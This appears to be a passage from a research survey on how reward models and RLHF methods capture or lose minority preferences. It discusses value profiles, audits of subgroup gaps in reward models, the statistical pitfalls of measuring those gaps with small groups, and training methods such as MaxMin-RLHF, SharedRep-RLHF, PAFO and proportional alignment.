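*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep more of the reasons behind each choice by having several simulated personas debate why someone might have preferred one reply, then deriving principles from the competing explanations. On two datasets of creative writing and other creative tasks, it predicted choices better on average than earlier ways of extracting principles. Language models also preferred its lists of principles.

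This could help with fine-grained values, because a second or third reason for a choice may be the one that matters in an unusual case. It is less clear that it helps minorities, because the debate produces several explanations for one person's choice rather than recording that several people want different things. The personas are simulated, and the evaluation of the lists also relied on models.

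### A written profile for each person

Summarising each person's values separately avoids having to fit everyone's into one list. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, do this with two language models. An encoder turns some of a person's ratings into a short description of the values behind them, and a decoder uses only that description to predict how the person rated other items. The researchers train only the decoder, so that the profiles stay in ordinary language.

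They measure how much a profile reveals by how much it improves the decoder's predictions for people who were not in its training data:

usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

They also give a decoder the original ratings and compare the two results. Suppose the decoder's loss is 1 bit per rating with no information about the person, 0.8 with their ratings and 0.86 with their profile. The ratings then provide 0.2 bits and the profile 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of the usable information.

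On the four largest datasets, which cover opinions, toxicity, hate speech and moral judgments, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information. They were more informative than demographic details on every dataset that included such details, except one about political opinions, where party politics predicts a great deal. The researchers also tested the profiles on choices between chatbot replies from PRISM, but with only 8,000 ratings, the results were too noisy to conclude much about reward models.

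The 70% is an average over people. If everyone's ratings were equally informative, profiles could keep 74% for 95% of people and nothing for the other 5%. Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of who is poorly represented to future work. They expect profiles to work less well for people whose values are hard to put into words, and they tested only profiles in English.

The measure also excludes values that the ratings never revealed. If none of a person's ratings involved grief, a profile could keep 100% of the usable information and still omit what that person would want when grieving.

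### Sorting people into a few profiles

Sorensen and colleagues also tested how much predictive power remains when many people share a profile. They drew 100 candidate profiles at random and calculated how well each one predicted each person's ratings. An algorithm then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each person was matched to the profile that fit them best.

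Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% for political opinions. Eight profiles gave roughly as good predictions as a profile for each person. Clustering worked much less well for hate speech and moral judgments, where the researchers report only that it kept at least 20% of the usable information.

The first two results fit the idea that people's values vary along a few dimensions, and the other two fit it less well. In the moral judgments dataset, the "raters" are about 4,500 individual values, rights and duties, such as individual liberty, rather than people. The result suggests that a long list of distinct values doesn't reduce to a few types, but it is weak evidence of how much people differ. The hate speech ratings came from 864 people and are better evidence on that point, though Sorensen and colleagues can't rule out that their algorithm failed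 to find the best clusters.

With two toxicity profiles, the main difference was how easily people took offence. The descriptions did not include more nuanced views, such as that context and intent matter, until there were four profiles. Demographic groups were also spread almost evenly across the four profiles, so demographic categories would not have revealed who held these views.

As with low-rank rewards, choosing profiles by total loss puts small groups at a disadvantage, because capturing a mild difference within the majority can save more bits in total than adding a separate profile for a small minority. The 100 random candidate profiles may not even include one for a small group.

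### Reading and correcting a summary

A major advantage of a written summary is that the people it leaves out can read it and ask for a change, which nobody can do with a network's weights. In the earlier calculations, a model needed about 170 relevant comparisons before a rare exception was worth including, but a person can add the exception to a written list in one sentence.

Bell and colleagues' survey provides some evidence that readers notice omissions. Fifty participants who rated principles one at a time saw little difference between the new list and the original method's. Another 51 saw both lists in full, and 80% of them preferred the new one. One explained that the other list didn't cover ethical reporting. But these readers could compare two lists, and a gap may be harder to spot in a single list. Bell and colleagues regard their lists only as candidates, which the people affected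 should discuss and approve before anyone trains a model on them.

Individuals could correct their own profiles in a similar way. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit a profile or create one in an interview, which would also let them keep some values private. Edits should usually have the expected effect on predictions, because when the researchers gave a language model two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. They have not yet tested whether people feel their profiles represent them well.

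A correction helps only if the model follows it. In the test with reversed choices, the lists raised GPT-4o's agreement to 66%, but they raised the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's only from 36% to 39%, because it largely kept to its own preferences. Newer models are probably better at following unusual instructions, but they may still interpret them differently from one another. When Clifford and colleagues had different models apply the same principle, they favoured the same reply only about 73% of the time. Someone who adds "be respectful of faith" to a list therefore can't be sure which replies a model will count as respectful.

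## Measured gaps between groups in reward models

Finding out what a reward model has missed takes an audit, whereas people can notice what is missing from a written list by reading it. Auditors usually compare the model's scores with the choices of people from different demographic groups. The subgroup gap is the difference between groups in how often the model agrees with their members' choices. Audits have found these gaps in many models, though the largest reported figures come from groups of only a few people. Most audits compare finished models, which makes it hard to tell how much simplicity contributes to the gaps.

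### Agreement with religious, ethnic and other groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on data from PRISM, whose participants chatted with language models and rated their replies as well as answering the survey. For each pair of replies that a participant had rated, the researchers checked whether the reward model gave the higher score to the reply the participant rated higher. They did this for groups defined by nine attributes, then subtracted the agreement rate of the worst-served group from that of the best-served one. These are the results for six of the attributes:

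| Attribute | Smallest group | Gap in points, across nine models | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 people (Sikh) | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 people (basic) | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 8 people (Indigenous) | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 43 people (Middle East) | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Gender | 20 people (non-binary) | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
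| Age | 95 people (65 or over) | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |

Reward models seem to treat religious groups much less equally than genders. But the three attributes with the widest gaps also have the smallest groups.

### Why small groups produce large gaps

Suppose a reward model agreed with every religious group exactly 60% of the time, which is roughly what models achieve on PRISM. The 711 non-religious participants had 14,049 exchanges with language models. Counting one comparison per exchange, their measured agreement rate would typically be off by about 0.4 points. The three Sikh participants had only 52 exchanges, so theirs would typically be off by 6.8 points:

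√(0.6 × 0.4 / 52) ≈ 0.068

A best-minus-worst gap includes chance differences between groups, because it compares the highest score with the lowest. With ten religious groups of these sizes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 11 points, or about 7 if every pair of replies counts as a separate comparison. The median gap across the nine models was 10.1 points. For gender, chance would produce a gap of only about 2 points, so much of the contrast between religion and gender could come from the number and size of the groups. Testing nine models does not average out these chance differences, because all nine are evaluated on the same three Sikh participants.

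Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects most common measures of inequality between groups. For the variance, they derive the size of the error exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The second term is large when some groups are small, and it makes groups look unequal even if the model treats them identically. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of it. On a standard dataset about income, the differences between groups were significant under the usual measures but not after this correction. Auditors could instead leave out small groups, but then they would learn nothing about the people most likely to be overlooked.

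A significance test takes group size into account. In one of the nine models, a 10.1-point gap by religion was not statistically significant, while in another, a gap of only 2 points by marital status was. Differences by religion were significant in the other eight models, so they are probably not all due to chance. However, the test treats comparisons as independent, and each participant supplied many of them, so the results look more certain than they are.

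The evidence is better for location, where the median model had a gap of 5.8 points and chance would produce one of about 3.5. Part of the religion gap may well be real too, but PRISM has too few members of most religions to show how large that part is.

### A repair that equalises scores

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as if it belonged to each group, and compared a reward model's scores for the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian ones −6.94, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. This is weaker evidence than real people's choices, because the answers reflect GPT-4o's portrayal of each group. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the scores of image reward models also vary with the race and gender of the people shown.

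The researchers' repair method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), takes pairs of these imitation answers that received very different scores and trains the reward model to score them equally. It minimises

(1 − λ) × average (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here a₁ and a₂ are answers from two groups to the same question x. The second term penalises moving the model's weights θ away from their original values θ₀. Without it, the model could minimise the loss by giving every answer the same score.

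FaRM reduced the average subgroup gap across the nine attributes from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a small Gemma model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for a small Llama model. Both models also became worse at picking the better reply on a standard benchmark. Gemma lost 3 to 6 points in each of the benchmark's four categories, and Llama lost 5 to 11, including 5 on safety.

Some of the improvement may come from this loss of accuracy. If every group's agreement rate moved halfway towards 50%, every gap would halve, though nobody would be better off. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some poorly served groups, so lost accuracy cannot explain all of the improvement. They also tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

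If FaRM works as intended, it makes the model neutral between, say, a religious and a secular answer. That removes a disadvantage for religious users, but the model still cannot give each user the answer they would prefer.

### The same replies in African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models choose between a better and a worse reply, and used published rules to convert the prompts and replies into the dialect. The correct choices stayed the same.

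All 17 reward models did worse on the converted text, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average error rate rose from about 22% to 26%. In one case, a model preferred a refusal when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was written in mainstream English, but preferred the reply that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

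The conversion could account for part of the drop. Speakers of the dialect had rated texts produced by one of the two rule sets 4.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. A reward model might do worse on any text with so many unusual spellings. Comparing the results with equally altered text in no particular dialect would help separate the effect of the spellings from the effect of the dialect.

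The models scored 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, with one version in mainstream English and the other in African American Language. Six models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream English versions, nine gave higher scores to the African American Language versions, and two showed no significant difference. But most of these texts were social media posts, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt, which is not how reward models are normally used.

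The RewardBench test measures whether a model can apply the same judgment in another dialect. Its correct answers came from the original benchmark, so it does not show whether speakers of the dialect want different things. A model could close this gap completely and still miss values that are more common among those speakers.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

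The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched Southerners with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

The ranking may partly reflect how divided each group is, so it doesn't establish that the models favor Southern opinions. If a model scores both answers to a yes-or-no question equally, its scores convert to 50% for each. That is 5 points from a group that splits 55 to 45, but 40 points from one that splits 90 to 10. Such a model will therefore be closer to divided groups than to united ones. People with strong ideologies probably agree with one another more than most groups do, which may put them further from the models.

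### Benchmark scores and bias

If groups are badly served only because reward models are inaccurate, more accurate models should have smaller gaps. Song, Yao and colleagues reported this pattern in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025). They had eight reward models score 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight fields, treating the fields as social groups. The difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring fields was 10% and 12% of the average score for the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, and between 40% and 263% for the other six.

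Those percentages mean little, because adding ten points to all of a model's scores would change the percentages but not the model's preferences. Song and colleagues also ran a statistical test that such a shift does not affect, and by that test the top-ranked model had the second-largest differences between fields. Scientific fields are also a very indirect stand-in for social groups.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models, 24 of which had RewardBench scores. In one test, each model chose between a continuation of a text that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. Models with higher RewardBench scores avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), but the correlation for gender was −0.37 and not statistically significant.

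An overall score can hide differences between kinds of stereotype. One highly ranked model chose the continuation that went against the stereotype 49% of the time overall, close to an even split, but the rate was 57% for race, 60% for religion, 42% for occupations and 36% for gender. The religion result is based on only 78 pairs and could be due to chance.

Avoiding stereotypes sometimes meant choosing irrelevant text. When another model had to choose between a stereotypical continuation and an irrelevant one, it chose the irrelevant one 56% of the time. This fell to about 13% when the prompt asked it to continue the text, so the result depends heavily on how the task is worded. The tests also measure stereotypes about groups, and a reward model could avoid every stereotype while still agreeing less often with those groups' own choices.

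### What each explanation predicts

At least five causes could produce a subgroup gap, and several may operate at once. They predict roughly the following:

| Cause | More data from the same mix of people | A larger model | Training with information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few raters from the group | Narrows slowly if the prompts reveal the group | Little change | Helps if enough members took part |
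| Values inherited from pretraining | Narrows | May stay or grow | Little change |
| Noisier choices in the group | No change | No change | No change |
| Pooling of conflicting preferences | No change | No change | Narrows |
| Simplicity | Narrows | Narrows if capacity was the limit | Narrows, given enough data |

If a group's choices are harder to predict without being noisier, both more data and a larger model should help.

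Evidence on model size is inconclusive. Li and colleagues thought that larger models tended to be fairer, but those models also had different training data. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the smallest gap for age (1.0 points) and the largest gap for religion (16.1 points).

### Who labelled the data

Li and colleagues suspect that the location gaps arise because companies hire many of their raters in a few regions with low wages and good English, but they didn't test this. Two of their models started from the same base model but learned from different preference datasets, and their location gaps were 8.1 and 5.1 points. This suggests that the data matters, though the datasets differed in more than who labelled them.

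Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier to show that African American Language is rare in preference datasets. They call this a plausible partial explanation for the drop in accuracy. A stronger test of this explanation would vary the share of raters or texts from a group while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. Chakraborty and colleagues did something similar with simulated users, and the reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell to chance when the majority was twice the minority's size.

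Recruiting more raters from a group might not fix every problem in the data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models gave words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", some of the lowest scores. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in replies that raters rejected as harmful. If so, the models have learned a simple association between the words and harm, and they need training examples of harmless replies that mention these groups.

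### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model may keep some value biases of the language model it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models on 54 versions of the same question. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

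To find the cause, they trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In other runs, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, more data made the difference smaller, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

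Two published reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved parts of the original language model. Using a larger model may not narrow the gap either, because when the researchers compared the language models directly, the difference between "love" and "freedom" generally grew with model size.

These experiments are good evidence that pretraining affects a reward model's values. They covered one-word answers and did not measure agreement with groups of people, so they don't show how much inheritance contributes to subgroup gaps. If inheritance were the main cause, changing the base model should change which groups fare worst. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found some support for this, since the link between benchmark scores and avoiding racial and religious stereotypes disappeared among models from the same family.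 Elle's finding that different models rank groups similarly is evidence against it, unless the base models have the same leanings.

The effect of inheriting preferences from the base model is also hard to separate from the effect of a simplicity bias, because a preference the base model already has takes fewer bits to learn. In both cases, the gap should narrow as the data grows.

### Noisier or harder choices

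A reward model that represented everyone's preferences perfectly would still agree less often with people who chose less consistently. If members of one group followed their own preferences 90% of the time and members of another 75%, this model would show a subgroup gap of 15 points.

Ties can have the same effect. As written, Li and colleagues' formula counts equal ratings as a preference for the second reply, which a model would match about half the time by chance. If the model agreed with 65% of real preferences in every group, a group that tied 20% of its pairs would show 62% agreement, and one that tied 5% would show about 64%.

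The groups also discussed different topics. Sikh participants most often discussed controversial subjects, while the other main religious groups most often chose their own topics. If replies about controversies are harder to compare, the model's ratings would match Sikh participants' preferences less often for reasons unrelated to their religion.

Having people judge the same replies twice can help show whether noise explains a gap between groups. If a reward model agrees with one group less often than another, and that group's members are also less consistent across their two judgments, noise is the likelier explanation. Comparing groups on the same prompts would show whether the choice of topic contributes to the gap.

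### Pooling and simplicity

If pooling causes a gap, information about the user should help narrow it. Elle tested this by adding the user's group to the prompt in three ways, such as a short biography or an instruction to answer as a member of the group. The effects were very small, and most models matched the groups better without this information.

This is weak evidence against pooling. Standard preference data does not record who made each choice, so the models had little chance to learn how a user's group should affect the score. Eldagla and colleagues ran a stronger test by training reward models with personal terms, which barely improved predictions for real people. Conflict between people therefore probably explains little of the average error on such data, though it could still matter for a small group.

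An experiment to isolate the effect of simplicity would train the same base model on the same choices several times, changing only the penalty for complexity, and measure the subgroup gap each time. The pruning studies come closest, but they measured errors on images and speech. The audits compared finished models that differ in many ways, so they cannot measure what share of a gap comes from simplicity.

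A preference for simple rules is a more plausible cause of some gaps than of others. African American Language is visible in the text, so a reward model could in principle learn to score it correctly. If the drop in accuracy is real, too few examples and a preference for simple rules would together explain it well. A user's religion or country is often missing from the text, so a more complex model would lack that information too. For those gaps, noise, pooling and the choice of raters are more likely explanations.

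### Why demographic groups are a poor proxy

An audit by demographic group can miss a value minority entirely. Suppose a reward model agrees with people who hold some unusual value 40% of the time and with everyone else 65% of the time. If 30% of one group and 10% of another hold the value, the model agrees with the two groups 57.5% and 62.5% of the time. The subgroup gap is the difference in shares multiplied by the gap between holders and non-holders:

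(0.30 − 0.10) × 25 points = 5 points

If 10% of each group held the value, the subgroup gap would be zero, no matter how badly the model served the people who held it. A method such as FaRM would have no gap to correct.

Members of a group also disagree with one another. Mire and colleagues found that reward models favour replies in mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language. This looks like a bias against the dialect's speakers, though they cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Other speakers may well want a chatbot to reply in the dialect, and an average for the whole group cannot represent both preferences. Sorensen and colleagues found that written value profiles are usually more informative than demographic details, which also suggests that auditors should group people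 by what they want.

Researchers could use PRISM's written answers for such an audit. For example, they could compare how often a reward model agrees with the 76 people who objected to humanlike chatbots and with the 131 who asked for them. Participants averaged about 18 exchanges, so a gap of about 4 points between the two groups should be distinguishable from chance. For the eleven people who asked for care for the environment, the gap would have to be about 7 points, or more if each person's choices tend to be similar.

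## Training methods that protect minority preferences, and what they cost

An audit can show that a reward model serves some people badly, but fixing the model requires a different training method. A minority value can disappear because too few comparisons involve it, because a single score cannot represent disagreement, or because the final training step makes nearly every answer follow the majority's preference. No method yet addresses all three causes, and some protect minorities by giving the majority worse answers.

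### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues, who argued that a pooled reward must leave some group short, proposed MaxMin-RLHF as a remedy. The developer has to know which choices came from the same person and decide in advance how many groups to look for. The method then works like this:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives their choices the highest probability.
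3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Calculate how much reward the current chatbot earns from each group's model.
5. Train the chatbot a little towards the group with the lowest reward, with the usual penalty for drift. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

Using a separate reward model for each group avoids the problem of pooling their preferences, and training for the worst-off group keeps the majority from dominating the final step. But splitting the data worsens any shortage, because each reward model learns only from its own group's choices.

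Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, using GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of user groups with opposite tastes. By the fourth round, the algorithm had sorted every simulated user into the right group. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbot's answers to 50 instructions with the original model's. Judged by the minority's tastes, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of a chatbot trained on a single reward that pooled the preferences of ten majority users for every minority user. Its win rate was also slightly higher when judged by the majority's tastes.

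That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the method learned from groups of equal size. When the pooled reward was also learned from equal groups, the method's advantage was 2 to 8 points for one group and 1 to 2 for the other. With only 50 instructions, much of that could be chance.

### Borrowing from everyone else's choices

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the MaxMin-RLHF paper's film-review experiment with smaller minorities, and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF worked nearly as well for them as for the majority. The error in a group's learned reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the group made. If a 1% group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the limit on its error is ten times what it would be with all 10,000. A rule that favours the worst-off group may then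 train the chatbot on the least reliable reward.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the worst-off rule but builds every group's reward from the same few functions, much as a low-rank reward does for individuals. Everyone's choices help train the shared functions, and a group's own choices only have to determine how much weight each function gets in its reward.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error then shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, but this cannot hold for very small groups. If a group made a single comparison, its mix would stay almost unknown however many choices other people made. The proof wrongly treats the groups' errors as all the same. Still, a mix of two functions takes far less data to learn than a whole reward model.

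They tested the method on three tasks, and the main paper gives results for two, both with simulated preferences. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority mostly wanted a positive tone but also some brevity. The method exploits this overlap, as the extended version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), points out. For school mathematics, the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions, but both cared somewhat about correctness. The table gives the minority's average score. A chatbot trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

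| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped the smallest groups most. On mathematics, separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own gains little from functions fitted mainly to other people. The MaxMin scores for mathematics are erratic, with a 5% minority doing worse than a 1% minority, so any single figure is weak evidence. These results cover only the minority, so they don't show what the majority lost.

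The worst-off rule also needs extra data to identify which group is worst off. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next, so halving Δ multiplies that number by 16.

### Giving the reward model information about the user

A reward model that uses information about the user can score the same reply differently for different people, so serving one group better need not mean serving another worse. But *PAFO* reports that personalised reward models still serve people with rare preferences worse. On Personal-LLM, a dataset of simulated users, variational preference learning predicted 87% of the majority's choices but only 50% of the minority's.

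PAFO trains a reward model on everyone's choices, then makes a copy for each minority group and trains it further on that group's choices alone. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the score gaps between responses, using whichever earlier model matches each person's group. Developers need group labels for this training, but the finished model uses only the user's ID and some of their earlier choices. The table compares its accuracy with that of other methods on Personal-LLM and on DSP, a second dataset with common and rare preference styles.

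| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| Personalised model (P-RLHF) | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Extra weight on the minority | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

On DSP, extra weight raised the minority's score by 3 points over the ordinary personalised model and lowered the majority's by 2. PAFO raised the minority's score by about 5 points without lowering the majority's. At least part of the usual trade-off therefore seems to come from the training method rather than from a real conflict between groups. But PAFO improves only the reward model, so a developer who trained one chatbot for everyone would still have to decide whose reward to use.

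In 2026, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* introduced Preference-Aware RLHF, which also separates conflicting preferences while the reward model is learning. In a controlled setting, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. If the overall figure is an average over the groups, accuracy for the best-served group also rose, from at most 62.8% to at least 67.9%. FaRM, which trains a reward model to score different groups' answers equally, may instead narrow the gap at that group's expense. However, the test of Preference-Aware RLHF did not include noise, the main danger when fitting separate rewards to small groups.

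### Giving each view its share

Kim and colleagues try to prevent the majority from taking over in the final training step without any record of who made which choice. Their goal is a chatbot that gives each reply about as often as people rank it first. They ask four things of a method:

- Monotonicity: if a reply rises in someone's ranking, the chatbot must not give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one reply to another, the chatbot must favour it.
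- Population-proportional alignment: a reply that a share w of people rank first must get at least α × w of the answers, for some α above zero.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences must not be able to push its favourite beyond a limit set by the group's size.

Without a penalty for drift, ordinary RLHF meets the first two conditions but not the others. Kim and colleagues' method meets all four. For each reply i, let uᵢ be the share of people who prefer it to its strongest opponent. Anyone who ranks i first prefers it to every opponent, so no more than uᵢ of people can rank it first. The chatbot then gives replies in proportion to these upper limits:

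π(i) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

The main guarantee is that every reply gets at least 1 / (u₁ + … + u_M) times its proportional share.

Suppose again that 80% of people rank a secular reply first, a mixed one second and a religious one third, while 20% rank them in reverse. The upper limits on the share of people who rank each reply first are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. Dividing each limit by 1.2, the chatbot gives the secular reply 67% of the time and each of the others 17%. The religious reply therefore gets 83% of its proportional share of 20%, which is the minimum the formula guarantees. The chatbot also gives the mixed reply 17% of the time, although nobody ranks it first, because pooled comparisons cannot rule out that some people do.

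The guarantee weakens as the number of replies grows. For example, people might split 50–50 between any two of ten secular replies, while 20% prefer a religious reply to all ten. The limits would then add up to 5.2, and the religious reply would get only 4% of the answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share for every population, where M is the number of replies. A chatbot can word one opinion in many ways, so a developer would have to group replies by viewpoint before applying the method.

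Proportionality also means that fewer people get what they want. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary RLHF. But every film got at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some films nothing. Developers can adjust a setting to choose a point between the two methods.

The loss in performance was smaller when Kim and colleagues trained a language model on preferences about style. Its win rate over the original model was 84.0%, compared with 84.8% for direct preference optimisation, and the group furthest below its proportional share received 50% of that share, up from 38%. These figures are rough because GPT-4.1 simulated the preferences and classified the replies.

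### How much a few people should count

The worst-off rule goes much further than proportionality in favouring small groups. Suppose two groups want opposite replies equally strongly, and the chatbot can't tell which group a user belongs to. Ignoring the penalty for drift, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | How often the minority gets its reply | Users satisfied, 20% minority | Users satisfied, 1% minority |
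|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | Never | 80% | 99% |
| Proportional | 20% or 1% of the time | 68% | 98% |
| Worst-off group first | 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

*MPO* (2025), a paper on combining preferences, shows that the worst-off rule is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to give the chatbot the lowest total. Here each of the two groups gets a weight of one half, whatever its size, so each member of a 1% minority counts as much as 99 members of the majority.

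The trade-off is much smaller if some replies suit both groups, as in the original film-review experiment, where a review could be both positive and short. The objection about influence is strongest when no reply suits both.

The rule also depends on comparing scores between groups, and people's choices alone cannot justify that comparison. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but makes the group look better off, so the algorithm would stop training for that group. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by restricting the form of the reward, which fixes the zero point. That makes the comparison well defined, but it doesn't show that two groups with equal scores are equally satisfied.

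The worst-off rule can even work against a minority that feels more strongly than the majority. If the majority gains 1 unit from its reply and the minority gains 5 from its own, the two groups benefit equally when the minority gets its reply only 17% of the time. People who care a great deal about a reply get it less often under this rule because they need it less often to reach the same benefit. Yet if the minority made up 20% of people, giving everyone the minority's reply would produce the highest average benefit.

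### Collecting choices from the people a model predicts worst

None of these training rules can recover a value that the data barely contain. In the earlier calculation, an exception for a visible minority required about 170 comparisons from its members, however small the group was. If people are recruited at random, the total number of comparisons needed therefore grows about tenfold when the group shrinks from 1% of people to 0.1%. Developers can avoid most of that growth by deliberately recruiting members of the group, though they still have to find them.

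Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses an AI to predict people's choices and can afford to ask for the real answer in only 20% of comparisons. They estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be by checking it against the predictions of three other models. Each possible question then gets a priority of roughly

expected correction × weight of the person × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

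U measures, from 0 to 1, how accurate the training labels are for that person so far. If ρ is 1, U makes no difference. If ρ is −5, a question to someone with a U of 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as an equally useful question to someone with a U of 0.9. The algorithm asks the question with the highest priority, updates U and repeats until the budget runs out.

The trained chatbot would have predicted people's choices better with correct labels for every comparison than with AI labels alone. With real answers for 20% of the comparisons, the method achieved 75% to 86% of that average improvement. BAL-PM, an existing method that selects informative questions regardless of whom they help, achieved 50% to 59%. The absolute difference was small, at 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale.

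Favouring one group took questions away from others. When ρ was 1, doubling the weight of a designated 10% of people gave them over a third of the questions. This change made their labels 9 to 10 points more accurate but lowered accuracy for the average person and for the worst-served 10%. Setting ρ to −5 reduced both losses.

After training, these priorities hardly mattered. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, no measure of the chatbot's accuracy varied by more than 0.13 points. Asking informative questions helped much more than deciding whom to favour. The people and their labels were synthetic, so we don't know whether real minorities would benefit as much.

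The method could also overlook a minority whose choices every AI model mispredicts in the same way. If the main model and the other three all assign a 95% probability to a choice, the estimated squared error is about 0.05. If the person chooses the opposite, the true error is 0.90. The algorithm would be unlikely to ask that person, even though the answer would be very informative. Asking some people at random would help catch such cases.

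### When nobody knows the groups

Most of these methods require information about which people belong to the same group, and pooled comparisons don't contain it. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* reports a simulation with two opposed groups. The pooled model's predicted choice rates were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the whole population, but by about 25 for each group. A developer who checked only the overall fit would miss most of the error.

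Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking people to compare three replies at a time. This would distinguish the two populations in Kim and colleagues' earlier example, which look identical in pairwise comparisons but differ in how many people rank the mixed reply first.

Linking each person's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, is another solution, but it can create groups out of noise. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and picks reply B 26% of the time, and each person answers three similar questions. An algorithm set to find two groups can group together everyone who picked B at least twice. It would then report a false 17% minority that picks B 70% of the time. The developer could detect the mistake by asking each person one more similar question, because both groups would pick B at the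 same rate.

The problem is worse if people's answers don't express settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot, or interpret the same question differently. They say this is common for judgments about values. A method that protects every recorded disagreement would also protect some that arise in these ways.

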